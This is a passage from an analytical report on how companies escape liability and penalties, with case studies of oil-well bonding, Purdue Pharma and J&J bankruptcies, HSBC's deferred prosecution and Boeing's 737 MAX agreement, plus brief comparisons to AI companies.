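Parent companies can still lose under the Bestfoods test. In *United States v. EES Coke Battery* (2026), a federal court in Michigan applied it to air pollution from a plant that makes coke for steel production. The law firm Verrill explains in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2026) that the subsidiary that owned the plant had no employees. Its parent companies' staff ran the plant and decided not to install more pollution controls. The court imposed a $100m penalty and ordered $20m in funding for a local air-quality committee.

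The companies had saved about $70m by not complying, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A $100m penalty alone would outweigh that saving only for a company that thought it had more than a 70% chance of having to pay. Under the ruling, a parent company that sets a tight budget but leaves environmental decisions to its subsidiary is also less exposed to liability than one that sends its own staff to run the plant.

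### Selling the liability

Texas's bond rule moved wells from small firms to larger ones, but later research finds that wells usually move the other way as they age. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied well transfers in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells were especially likely to end up with low-revenue firms.

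About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, according to NBER's research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a transfer, wells that no longer produce are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that stayed with their operator. Small firms may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, and wells that go to small firms are more likely to keep producing. But a sale also lets a rich company pass the plugging bill to a buyer that may never pay it. The transfer data alone cannot show why a particular well was sold.

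A large enough bond would remove much of the advantage of selling to a poor buyer, but most bonds have been too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of the 13 states studied would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. On federal land, the average bond in 2018 was $2,122 per well, about 3% of the $71,000 it cost to plug a well and restore the site, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). The federal government later raised its minimum bond amounts, but a rule proposed in 2026 would return them to the levels of the 1950s and 1960s.

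Fixed bond amounts also cover a smaller share of cleanup as costs rise. One of Boomhower's sources put the average cost of plugging a Texas well in the early 2000s at $5,600 in 2012 dollars, while NBER gives a typical range of $20,000 to $180,000 today. A 2025 report to the New Mexico Legislature identified more than 3,000 barely productive wells in the state that will cost far more to clean up than they are likely to earn.

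Some proposals deal with timing instead. In May 2025 the Texas legislature passed a bill that sets a 15-year limit on how long an operator can leave a well inactive (McEwen, 2025, *Texas Bill Sets 15-year Limit for Inactive Oil and Gas Wells*). Armitage argued in an interview for Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that operators should post adequate bonds from the start of a well's life. At that point the well still has years of revenue ahead to pay for them.

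### Small harms and many firms

The Texas and Bestfoods studies both concern harms that are common and fairly easy to measure. Boomhower had records of more than 10,000 operators and 11,000 rule violations, and insurers could use similar records to judge which drillers were risky. A bond can also cover the damage from a single orphan well. Insurers have no comparable records for rare catastrophes, such as one at a nuclear plant or an AI company, and the damage could exceed any bond a firm could buy. Neither study tests whether financial security would make companies more careful to avoid such catastrophes.

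## Purdue Pharma and Johnson and Johnson: bankruptcy as a limit on liability

The small drillers in Texas had little money to begin with. Other owners could pay for the harm their businesses cause, but they arrange their finances so that the business facing the claims cannot.

The Sackler family took more than $10bn out of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, before the company filed for bankruptcy. The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) placed tens of thousands of cancer claims in a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. The family and J&J both tried to use these bankruptcies to end lawsuits against themselves, although neither was bankrupt.

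### Borrowing to shield assets

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s. The permit to run a cab, called a medallion, was worth about $275,000, but many owners had borrowed so heavily against theirs that accident victims could collect little from them. Owners also split large fleets into companies with two or three cabs each. One jury awarded $3.2m to a man left permanently disabled, who then settled for $132,000.

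The debts protected owners because, if the borrower goes bankrupt, a secured lender has first claim on a particular asset and accident victims share whatever is left. The owner also has to take the borrowed cash out of the company, for instance through dividends, share buybacks or high salaries, because the company receives as much cash as it owes.

In Che and Spier's example, a taxi owner needs $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the cab will earn $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. A secured lender that provides the $300 takes no risk, so in the model it charges no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victims get the $200.

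The owner can do better by borrowing $500 and paying out the extra $200 as a dividend. The medallion and the earnings together still cover the loan. The owner now has $200 for certain instead of a 90% chance of it, and the victims get nothing.

Paying victims before lenders would stop this, but Che and Spier find that it makes the owner less careful. A lender who loses everything in an accident has to ask for about $333 back on a $300 loan. That leaves the owner with $167 to lose, compared with $200 under the secured loan.

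To see the effect on care, suppose that driving carefully would halve the risk to 5% and costs the owner effort worth $9.50.

| How the owner borrows | Victims receive after an accident | Care saves the owner | Does the owner take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender paid first | $200 | $10.00 | Yes |
| $300, victims paid first | $500 | At most $9.21 | No |
| $500, lender paid first, $200 paid out | $0 | $0 | No |

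The $9.21 figure assumes that the lender trusts the owner to be careful and charges less interest. Care would save society $50 in every case, so the owner's incentive to be careful is weak even under the best arrangement.

Che and Spier propose that lenders rank ahead of victims up to a set limit and behind them for anything more. With a limit of $300, the careless owner could raise at most $180 of extra cash against the $200 of earnings. Those earnings are already worth at least that much to the owner on average, so borrowing more would gain nothing. Making lenders liable for the unpaid harm would reduce care even more than paying victims first would. The proposal depends on choosing a sensible limit, and businesses differ in how much they need to borrow.

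### Purdue's first guilty plea

OxyContin brought in enough cash for Purdue to pay its owners without borrowing. The owners had an early warning of possible claims in 2007, when an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers and agreed to pay $600m.

The prosecutor, Brownlee (2007), told the Senate in *Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee* that the penalty was 90% of the profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. It may have exceeded the profit from the false marketing, since Purdue would have sold some of the drug even with honest marketing. But under Becker's rule the right penalty depends on the harm and the odds of detection, not on the profit.

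In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge Jones said the law allowed a criminal fine of only $500,000. Purdue agreed to the other payments, including a $276.1m forfeiture and at least $130m to settle private claims. Three executives paid a total of $34.5m and avoided prison. Jones called whether to imprison them a close question, but prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew of the fraud.

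Jones also declined to order further payments to victims, because working out who had suffered from the false marketing could take years. Patients' lawsuits had mostly failed because they could not prove that the marketing had caused their injuries. At this stage Purdue could still pay, but it was, in economists' terms, escaping liability.

Purdue Pharma, which had not been the defendant, went on selling OxyContin under a five-year compliance agreement. In 2020 it admitted to a conspiracy that began in May 2007, the month the first plea was reported, and lasted until at least March 2017. It had told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it was working to stop the diversion of its drugs to illegal use. Meanwhile, according to the Justice Department, it marketed opioids to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect of diverting them.

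### The family's withdrawals

The family that owned Purdue had once taken about 15% of the company's revenue each year, but after 2007 it took about 70%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*. The payments totaled about $10.7bn between 2008 and 2018, and the family said that nearly half went to taxes on the business, as reported in OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal* (2026). More than half of the money went into offshore companies or into trusts that a bankruptcy court could not reach.

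A court can order owners to return money that they took out of the company to keep it from creditors, or that the company could not afford to pay them. Lawyers call such payments fraudulent transfers. The law professor Germain explains in *What's Next for the Sackler Family and for Creditors in Other Cases* that the time limits are strict. Federal bankruptcy law reaches back two years before the filing, and state law perhaps six, or longer if creditors could not have discovered the payments sooner.

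Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, so the federal limit reached back to September 2017 and the state limit to September 2013. According to the news service Reorg, a lawyer for the family told a court that the distributions had stopped in 2016. If so, the federal limit would have excluded all of them, and the state limit would have excluded those made before late 2013. The bankruptcy judge thought a fraudulent-transfer claim would be very hard to prove in any case. A creditor who won would still have had to collect from the trusts.

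The Justice Department alleged that family members had requested transfers to hinder future creditors. They paid $225m to settle this and other civil claims, with no finding of liability. The settlement did not protect any of them from criminal charges.

### What the 2020 penalties were worth

In 2020 Purdue agreed to a criminal fine of $3.544bn, a forfeiture of $2bn and a civil settlement of $2.8bn, a total of more than $8.3bn. It was already bankrupt, so these were mostly claims on a company that could not pay its existing creditors.

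A judge imposed the two criminal penalties in April 2026. The government will collect $225m, about 4% of the total, according to a Reuters report cited in KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). The Justice Department agreed to credit up to $1.775bn against the forfeiture for money Purdue gave to state, local and tribal governments. The $2.8bn was an ordinary unsecured claim in the bankruptcy.

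Prosecutors had a good reason not to insist on full payment. The forfeiture ranked ahead of other creditors' claims, and without the credit those creditors might have received nothing, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation of the Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11* (2025). A fine on an insolvent company comes largely out of its victims' share, and only the owners' money could increase the total available to pay claims.

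### The Supreme Court and the Sackler release

Purdue had filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows a company to keep operating while it negotiates a plan to pay its creditors. The filing halts lawsuits against the company. A court-approved plan binds even the creditors who voted against it.

Under the first plan, approved in 2021, the Sacklers would contribute $4.325bn over ten years. In return, the plan would bar all civil opioid claims against them, including those of people who objected to it. A district court struck it down, and the family then offered another $1.675bn, bringing the total to $6bn.

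The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four in June 2024. Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) explains that the majority saw bankruptcy's basic bargain as one in which debtors hand over virtually all their assets and are freed from their debts. The Sacklers wanted the benefit without handing over their assets. Supporters of the plan relied on a clause that allows "any other appropriate provision", but the majority read it in light of the clauses before it, which all concern the debtor. Congress had authorized such releases only for asbestos cases. The court did not question releases that claimants agree to, but it left open what counts as consent.

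After the ruling, the Sacklers agreed to pay $6.5bn to $7bn under a new plan. Claimants who choose to give up their right to sue the family receive a share of the money, and anyone who does not can still sue. More than 99% of the creditors who voted approved the plan, and the bankruptcy court confirmed it in November 2025.

Purdue's bankruptcy plan took effect on May 1, 2026. It provides about $7.4bn in cash, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026), an announcement from Purdue's own lawyers. Payments will continue for 15 years. Knoa Pharma, whose board the states appoint, replaces Purdue.

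### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

J&J faced claims, which it denied, that asbestos in its talc-based baby powder had caused ovarian cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. In 2021 it paid about $2.5bn after losing a single trial in Missouri, which it could easily afford with a market value of more than $400bn.

In October 2021 J&J used a procedure that lawyers call the Texas two-step, because Texas law allows one company to divide into two and choose which of them takes each asset and debt:

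1. J&J's consumer-products subsidiary became a Texas company.
2. It split in two. One new company took the consumer business and nearly all the assets, while the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims.
3. J&J and the new consumer company promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5bn.
4. LTL moved to North Carolina and filed for bankruptcy within days. The consumer business stayed outside the bankruptcy, and LTL asked the court to halt talc lawsuits against J&J as well.

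The funding promise was meant to protect the split from attack as a fraudulent transfer, but it also led to the bankruptcy's dismissal. ABI notes that federal courts of appeals differ on when to dismiss a Chapter 11 case, and that the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, requires a valid purpose and a debtor in financial distress. After the case moved to New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled in January 2023 that a company able to call on about $61.5bn was not in distress.

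LTL filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the court dismissed its first case, with a weaker funding promise and an offer to claimants of $8.9bn. The bankruptcy judge found that LTL was still not in immediate distress and dismissed the second case too. A company that tries the two-step in the Third Circuit therefore risks dismissal if it funds the subsidiary well enough to keep it out of distress, but if it provides much less, creditors may claim that the split cheated them.

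For its third attempt, J&J put the ovarian cancer claims into another company, Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy in Houston in September 2024 with a plan worth about $8bn that claimants had already voted on. In March 2025 the judge rejected the plan because the voting was seriously flawed and the plan released other parties without claimants' valid consent.

J&J decided not to appeal and went back to contesting the claims in ordinary courts, where it faced more than 67,000 plaintiffs in late 2025. That December a Baltimore jury awarded one woman more than $1.5bn, and J&J said it would appeal.

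The two-step has survived elsewhere. The paper company Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. The Fourth Circuit, which uses a test more favorable to debtors, has let that case continue even though Georgia-Pacific is solvent.

### The case for bankruptcy

Outside bankruptcy, the first claimants to win in court may take all the money and leave later ones with nothing. Justice Kavanaugh centered his dissent in the Purdue case on this problem. Purdue had agreed to cover many of the Sacklers' legal costs, so suits against the family could have drained the company. He saw no good reason to believe victims would recover anything without the release. Purdue's lawyers at Davis Polk put the claims at about $40 trillion and said more than 95% of those voting in the personal injury classes had accepted the earlier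 plan.

A bankruptcy fund can also pay people who would lose in court. Patients who could not prove that false marketing had injured them can claim from Purdue's fund, though some fear rejection because they cannot find decades-old prescriptions. J&J made a similar argument for resolving its talc cases in bankruptcy, where some juries had awarded plaintiffs enormous sums and others nothing. The first bankruptcy judge in its case agreed that a single settlement would serve claimants better than years of separate trials.

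The argument that bankruptcy divides money fairly among claimants is strong when a company cannot pay them all, as at Purdue. It is much weaker for J&J, because one talc victim's award would not have used up money that another needed. A solvent company also benefits from finality, but it can get that by offering settlements that claimants are free to refuse.

Both bankruptcies were slow. Purdue's plan took effect more than six and a half years after the company filed, partly because of the fight over the release. J&J's first two filings held up most talc trials for nearly two years and produced no settlement.

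### Reaching the owners and the parent company

Kavanaugh's fear that victims would get nothing did not come true. The Sacklers offered more after the ruling than before it, even though they could no longer force every claimant to accept. The threat of lawsuits seems to have helped claimants, although the new payments are spread over a longer period. This was also only one negotiation, and another family might act differently.

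The family will pay more than it kept after tax, at least in face value. If taxes took nearly half of the $10.7bn, roughly $5.5bn remained. But $5.5bn received in 2012 and invested at 5% a year would have grown to about $10.9bn by 2026, and the family has until about 2041 to finish paying. An owner who foresaw this outcome might still have found the withdrawals worthwhile.

The Supreme Court decided only that a bankruptcy court could not take away claimants' right to sue the Sacklers. No court ordered the family to pay Purdue's debts, and claimants would still have had to prove the family's own liability or recover the money it had withdrawn from the company. J&J likewise remained exposed to liability because people were suing it over its own conduct and because it had promised to fund LTL. Neither case changed the *Bestfoods* rule that a parent company is not ordinarily liable for a subsidiary's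 pollution.

Timing therefore matters. Claimants kept their rights against J&J because the split happened after they had sued, when courts could examine it. Much of the Sacklers' money had left Purdue too early to be recovered within the usual time limits. If a harm takes more than six years to come to light, whether from a drug or an AI system, the owners may have withdrawn the profits too long ago for anyone to recover them. Financial security that a company must post before it starts selling, like the drillers' bonds in Texas, does not depend on recovering those profits.

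## HSBC: a bank prosecutors judged too important to convict

HSBC, the London-based bank, had plenty of money. When it settled with US authorities in December 2012 over money laundering and sanctions violations, it agreed to hand over $1.256bn within five business days. Unlike in the Purdue case, nobody had to pursue its owners or recover assets from trusts. But officials were reluctant to seek a conviction because they feared the bank could lose its licence to operate in the United States, and that a financial crisis could follow.

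### What the bank admitted

US law requires banks to check for signs of money laundering, but from 2006 to 2010 HSBC's American subsidiary had far too few staff to do so. It gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until at least 2009, despite evidence of serious risk, and so failed to monitor more than $670bn in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers were depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash a day in Mexican accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. At least $881m of drug money, some of it from the Sinaloa cartel, passed through the American subsidiary.

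HSBC's violations of US sanctions were more deliberate. From the mid-1990s to 2006 it sent about $660m through US banks for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Staff removed the customers' names from payment messages or added notes such as "do not mention Iran". In 2003 the group's head of compliance acknowledged that altering messages could expose HSBC to legal action. The practice continued for three more years because HSBC granted its affiliates exemptions from its own policy.

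### What it paid

The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with HSBC covered four criminal charges and ran for five years. HSBC forfeited $1.256bn, the sum of the $881m in drug money and the $375m in sanctions transactions. It also paid $665m in civil penalties, for a total of $1.92bn. The US Treasury called the combined action the largest bank settlement in US history.

One analyst estimated that the $1.92bn penalty was about five weeks of HSBC's income, which implies roughly $20bn a year. Comparing the penalty with what the bank saved by breaking the law is a better test of whether it was large enough to deter. HSBC's American subsidiary spent $244m on money-laundering controls in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009. If it should have spent the 2011 amount in each year from 2006 to 2010, but actually spent the 2009 amount, it saved about $1.1bn. The penalty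 outweighs that saving only if the bank expects at least a 56% chance of being caught. This calculation is rough because some of the 2011 money may have gone on fixing old failures, and it leaves out whatever HSBC earned from the illegal business.

HSBC also accepted an independent monitor for five years. It had already replaced most of its top management and taken back bonuses from senior compliance officers. Prosecutors charged no HSBC executive or employee over the laundering or the sanctions violations, although the agreement left them free to do so.

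### How the Justice Department decided

The agreement attributes the Justice Department's decision to HSBC's cooperation and reforms, and does not mention financial stability. The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) gives a different explanation. Republican staff wrote the report, which the committee never formally adopted. The staff relied on Treasury emails because the Justice Department refused to hand over its records.

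On September 4, 2012, the head of the department's money-laundering section told other agencies on a call that it was considering whether to seek a guilty plea from HSBC. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated the bank, was on the call. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warning that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial panic.

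On the next call, the US regulator of national banks said a guilty plea would require the agency's head to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, its licence to operate as a bank. The FSA described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world and warned that even the threat of losing the charter could cause "a global financial disaster".

Senior Justice Department officials wanted to understand these consequences before deciding, so they asked the Treasury, which replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC executives at which the department offered a DPA instead of insisting on a guilty plea.

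The emails indicate that fear of collateral consequences probably decided the matter, though they are other agencies' accounts of the department's thinking. They also suggest that the fear rested on little analysis. The strongest warnings came from the bank's home government and regulator, and the House Financial Services Committee staff cite no estimate of how likely a disaster was.

The department gave HSBC a week to accept or reject the offer, but the two sides negotiated for another month. In the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the year's whole bonus. In the final version, senior executives could lose it, but the loss was no longer automatic. The House staff also argue that a late change protected employees who had processed payments linked to terrorism or weapons programmes. However, under another clause, individuals have no protection for the conduct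 described in the agreement, so the change seems to have helped only the bank.

In March 2013 Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might harm the national or even the world economy. In May he told the House that people had misconstrued this. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and the department would bring any case it could prove. HSBC had admitted the facts, so lack of proof does not explain the decision in its case.

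### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors had seen a conviction destroy a large firm. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of documents as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm after a six-week trial (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). According to *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, prosecutors charged the firm with witness tampering because destroying the documents was not itself obstruction of justice under the law at the time.

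After Andersen's conviction in June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission barred the firm from auditing public companies, which was its main business. The firm collapsed two months later and thousands of people lost their jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly. Werle writes in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* that no case has influenced the Justice Department's approach to corporate crime more. The department changed its policy to give more weight to collateral consequences and began encouraging prosecutors to negotiate DPAs.

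Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked whether Andersen's fate was typical. He found 51 publicly traded companies that US courts had convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that 36 were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms, and four had failed. Markoff attributed none of the four failures to the conviction. Many of the companies had also agreed to compliance programs in their guilty pleas, so prosecutors did not need a DPA to obtain reforms.

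The study is good evidence against using DPAs routinely, but weaker evidence about HSBC. Prosecutors chose which companies to convict, and may have spared those most likely to collapse. Even if all 51 had been just like HSBC, finding no failures among them would be statistically consistent with a failure risk of up to about 6%. That risk might be acceptable for an ordinary manufacturer, but not for a bank whose failure could start a global crisis.

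Markoff would allow DPAs only when a conviction threatens a company's core business. HSBC may have met that test, because its American subsidiary could not operate without its charter, just as Andersen could not survive without permission to audit.

### Two banks that pleaded guilty

Two prosecutions in 2014 are closer comparisons. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping American clients evade taxes, and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions. French officials had warned, much as the British had in 2012, that a heavy fine could force a bailout and that limits on the bank's dollar transactions could set off a systemic crisis. Neither plea caused a crisis. BNP Paribas paid $8.9bn, more than four times what HSBC had paid, and its shares rose the next morning.

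US agencies had softened the consequences by letting both banks keep their US licences and waiving rules that would otherwise have restricted a convicted bank's business, for example in managing pension funds.

HSBC would not have lost its charter automatically either, because the regulator would first have had to decide whether to hold a hearing. Authorities might therefore have agreed on a plan before any plea, and the FSA had asked for contingency plans. The regulator with power over the charter would have had to reassure markets in advance, because the FSA's main worry was that the mere threat of revocation would cause panic. But the authorities were rushing to finish before New York State's financial regulator, which had settled ahead of them that August with another British bank, Standard Chartered.

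Waivers make it safer to convict a bank, but a bank that knows it will keep its licences has less reason to fear a guilty plea more than a DPA.

A guilty plea also did not necessarily mean a larger fine relative to the wrongdoing. Werle cites a *Wall Street Journal* calculation that BNP Paribas paid at most 30 cents for each dollar of allegedly illegal transactions, while the Scottish bank RBS paid $3.13. By a similar measure, HSBC's $375m sanctions payment was about 57 cents per dollar.

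### How a capped threat changes the bargain

Werle gives an example of a bank that expects officials to protect it. The bank can make $500m from an illegal service, with a 10% chance of being caught and prosecuted. A fine of $5bn would wipe out the expected gain. But regulators believe that a fine of $2bn or more would endanger the financial system, and the bank's managers know this. Their expected fine is therefore at most $200m, which leaves an expected profit of at least $300m.

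The bank is in the same position as a judgment-proof firm with $2bn in assets. With the fine capped at $2bn, the chance of detection would have to rise from 10% to 25% to make the crime unprofitable. But the bank's cap depends on what managers believe prosecutors will do, so prosecutors can raise it by acting differently. After BNP Paribas paid $8.9bn, a bank that had assumed in 2012 that $2bn was the limit would have had to revise that assumption.

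HSBC does not fit Werle's example exactly, because it could have survived a much larger fine and officials were more worried about a conviction than about the money. In principle, prosecutors could have made up for the missing conviction by demanding more money. But British officials also objected to the amount, calling the proposed total of almost $2bn excessive and unfair.

A cap also makes banks less willing to cooperate with investigators. Suppose the right fine is $5bn, and prosecutors have an even chance of proving their case without the bank's help. They offer to reduce the fine to $2bn if the bank cooperates fully. Without a cap, refusing costs the bank $2.5bn on average, so it accepts. If the bank believes that no fine will exceed $2bn, refusing costs it only $1bn on average, and prosecutors would have to offer a fine below $1bn to get its help.

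Prosecutors rely heavily on that help to find out which employees broke the law. HSBC earned credit in its agreement for conducting internal investigations, making employees available for interviews and organising "voluminous evidence" for the department. Werle argues that such investigations can produce enough evidence to settle with the company but not enough to charge anyone. Prosecutors can then announce a large settlement and stop there. They charged individuals in only about a third of the federal corporate settlements reached from 2001 to 2014. They charged nobody at BNP Paribas, and Justice Department officials said the bank's delay in coming clean had made it hard to charge individuals.

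Werle proposes several remedies:

- Prosecutors should charge the responsible managers. Imprisoning a manager does not endanger the financial system, so the cap on the bank's punishment does not protect the people who run it.
- Settlements should require specific reforms, with an independent monitor to check them.
- The government should investigate for itself instead of depending on the company's own inquiry.
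- Congress should let judges review DPAs and reject those reached before prosecutors have properly investigated individuals. It should also ban NPAs with companies, since prosecutors could otherwise use them to avoid review.

Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, likewise finds the current system too lenient and notes that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. HSBC's shares rose on the day of its settlement, but this is limited evidence that the penalty was lenient. Shares can also rise after a severe penalty if investors had feared a conviction or a bigger fine.

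Werle applies his argument to any company the government considers too important to punish fully, including defence contractors and telecommunications providers. An AI company whose models run essential public services could become another such company, particularly if its managers expect the government to bail it out.

### Who supervises the agreement

The HSBC agreement let the Justice Department decide, "in its sole discretion", whether the bank had broken the terms. If it found a breach, prosecutors could revive the charges and use the bank's admissions against it. But officials who had avoided a conviction in 2012 for fear of a crisis would have had to risk that crisis to enforce the deal.

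Judge John Gleeson tried to provide some outside supervision. Federal trials must normally begin within 70 days, so the parties to a DPA need a court to suspend that deadline. Gleeson agreed to do so in July 2013, but only if he could oversee how the parties carried out the agreement. He required quarterly reports from the government.

In April 2015 the government told Gleeson that the monitor had found HSBC to be acting in good faith and making progress, but that in some areas the bank had been too slow and still had a great deal to do. The monitor also found that senior managers in one business line had not cooperated properly with internal compliance reviews. Gleeson then ordered the government to give him the monitor's full report. After a member of the public who had filed a complaint against HSBC wrote to the court, Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version.

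The government and HSBC both appealed, and won. In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Second Circuit held that a court may check that a DPA is genuine and not a trick to evade the trial deadline. Without evidence of impropriety, however, it may not judge whether the terms are good enough or monitor how the parties carry them out. The bank's slow progress did not count as such evidence. The court reasoned that the Constitution leaves charging decisions to prosecutors, who are better placed to weigh the strength of a case and its value as a deterrent. Prosecutors had also argued that publishing the report would show criminals where HSBC's defences were weak.

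One of the three judges, Rosemary Pooler, agreed with the result but called for legislation to provide "meaningful oversight from the courts". The law professor Brandon Garrett, who had filed a brief in the case, made a similar criticism in *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He noted that Congress did not have corporate DPAs in mind when it wrote the trial-deadline law in the 1970s. He also argued that prosecutors should require monitors to publish much of their work. Without that, outsiders have little way to judge whether a bank has reformed.

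The agreement expired in December 2017. HSBC's *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) says the bank had "lived up to all of its commitments". Bloomberg's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017) explains that prosecutors could never bring the charges again once the court dismissed them.

The next month HSBC entered into another DPA. In 2010 and 2011 its currency traders used confidential information about two clients' planned transactions to trade for the bank's benefit, then moved the price of the pound against those clients. Because this happened before the 2012 agreement, the trading could not have breached that agreement. HSBC gained about $46.4m. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc Agrees to Pay More Than $100 Million*, the bank paid a $63.1m penalty and $38.4m in restitution and surrendered profit, after an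 earlier settlement of about $8m with one client. These payments totaled about $109.5m, so a bank that put its chance of being caught below 42% would still have expected to profit from the fraud.

This time prosecutors also charged an individual. In October 2017 a Brooklyn jury found HSBC's former head of foreign exchange cash trading guilty of fraud and conspiracy. The evidence may partly explain the difference, since the currency case concerned two transactions, while the money laundering resulted from years of understaffing that would be hard to blame on one person. That explanation is weaker for the sanctions violations, because someone at HSBC had to grant the exemptions that let them continue.

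## Boeing and the wider record of deferred prosecution

Prosecutors accepted that HSBC had kept the terms of its 2012 agreement, so they never had to decide whether to revive the charges. They did face that decision with Boeing. In May 2024 the Justice Department told a court that the company had broken the deferred prosecution agreement it signed after two fatal crashes. About eighteen months later, a judge dismissed the case at the department's request, without Boeing having pleaded guilty or stood trial.

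### Two crashes and one fraud charge

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and Boeing had changed the model's flight-control software, known as MCAS. Pilots' unfamiliarity with those changes caused the crashes, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

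A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what extra training pilots need for a new version of a plane. Boeing admitted that its employees deceived this group about MCAS, so the group relied on incomplete and inaccurate information to set the training requirement. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) the same day.

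Boeing was charged with deceiving a regulator, not with causing the deaths. A similar charge against an AI developer would require a government agency responsible for evaluating its models, since otherwise the company would have no official to deceive.

The table shows what Boeing agreed to pay in 2021 and the further payments it agreed to in 2025, after prosecutors found that it had broken the first agreement. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

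| Purpose | 2021 agreement | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6m | $243.6m |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770m | None |
| Fund for victims' families | $500m | $444.5m |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes | No set amount | At least $455m |
| Total | $2,513.6m | $1,143.1m |

Less than a tenth of the 2021 total was a penalty. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski, in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*, reported that Boeing would charge $743.6m against its earnings for the agreement. That equals the penalty plus the family fund, which suggests that Boeing had already accounted for the payments to airlines. If so, the agreement added less than a third of the announced $2.5bn to Boeing's costs.

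The families learned of the agreement too late to influence it. When a representative contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologized and blamed an internal miscommunication. Federal law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors, and Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2023 that the department had violated that right. He attributed the violation to a legal error, not bad faith, and held that he had no power to change the agreement.

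### How Boeing broke the agreement

The DPA ran for three years and required Boeing to maintain a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. On January 5, 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors had six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied. They declared a breach on May 14.

They acknowledged that Boeing had made considerable improvements, including better controls on what it told regulators. But it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories.

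Prosecutors connected poor manufacturing to fraud through Boeing's paperwork. Before delivering a 737 MAX to a US customer, the company certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs the certificate relies on records of how the plane was built. If workers miss a step and correct it later, they may have to remove and reinstall parts, which makes defects more likely. Incomplete records of that work could make the certificate false.

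Boeing's own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 found that such out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver a plane that was not airworthy. According to prosecutors, senior executives cared more about keeping planes moving through the factories than about reducing this risk. The compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the assessments. These were the department's findings, and Boeing did not formally accept them.

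### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor (Fortune, 2025) and that Boeing could veto the government's choice.

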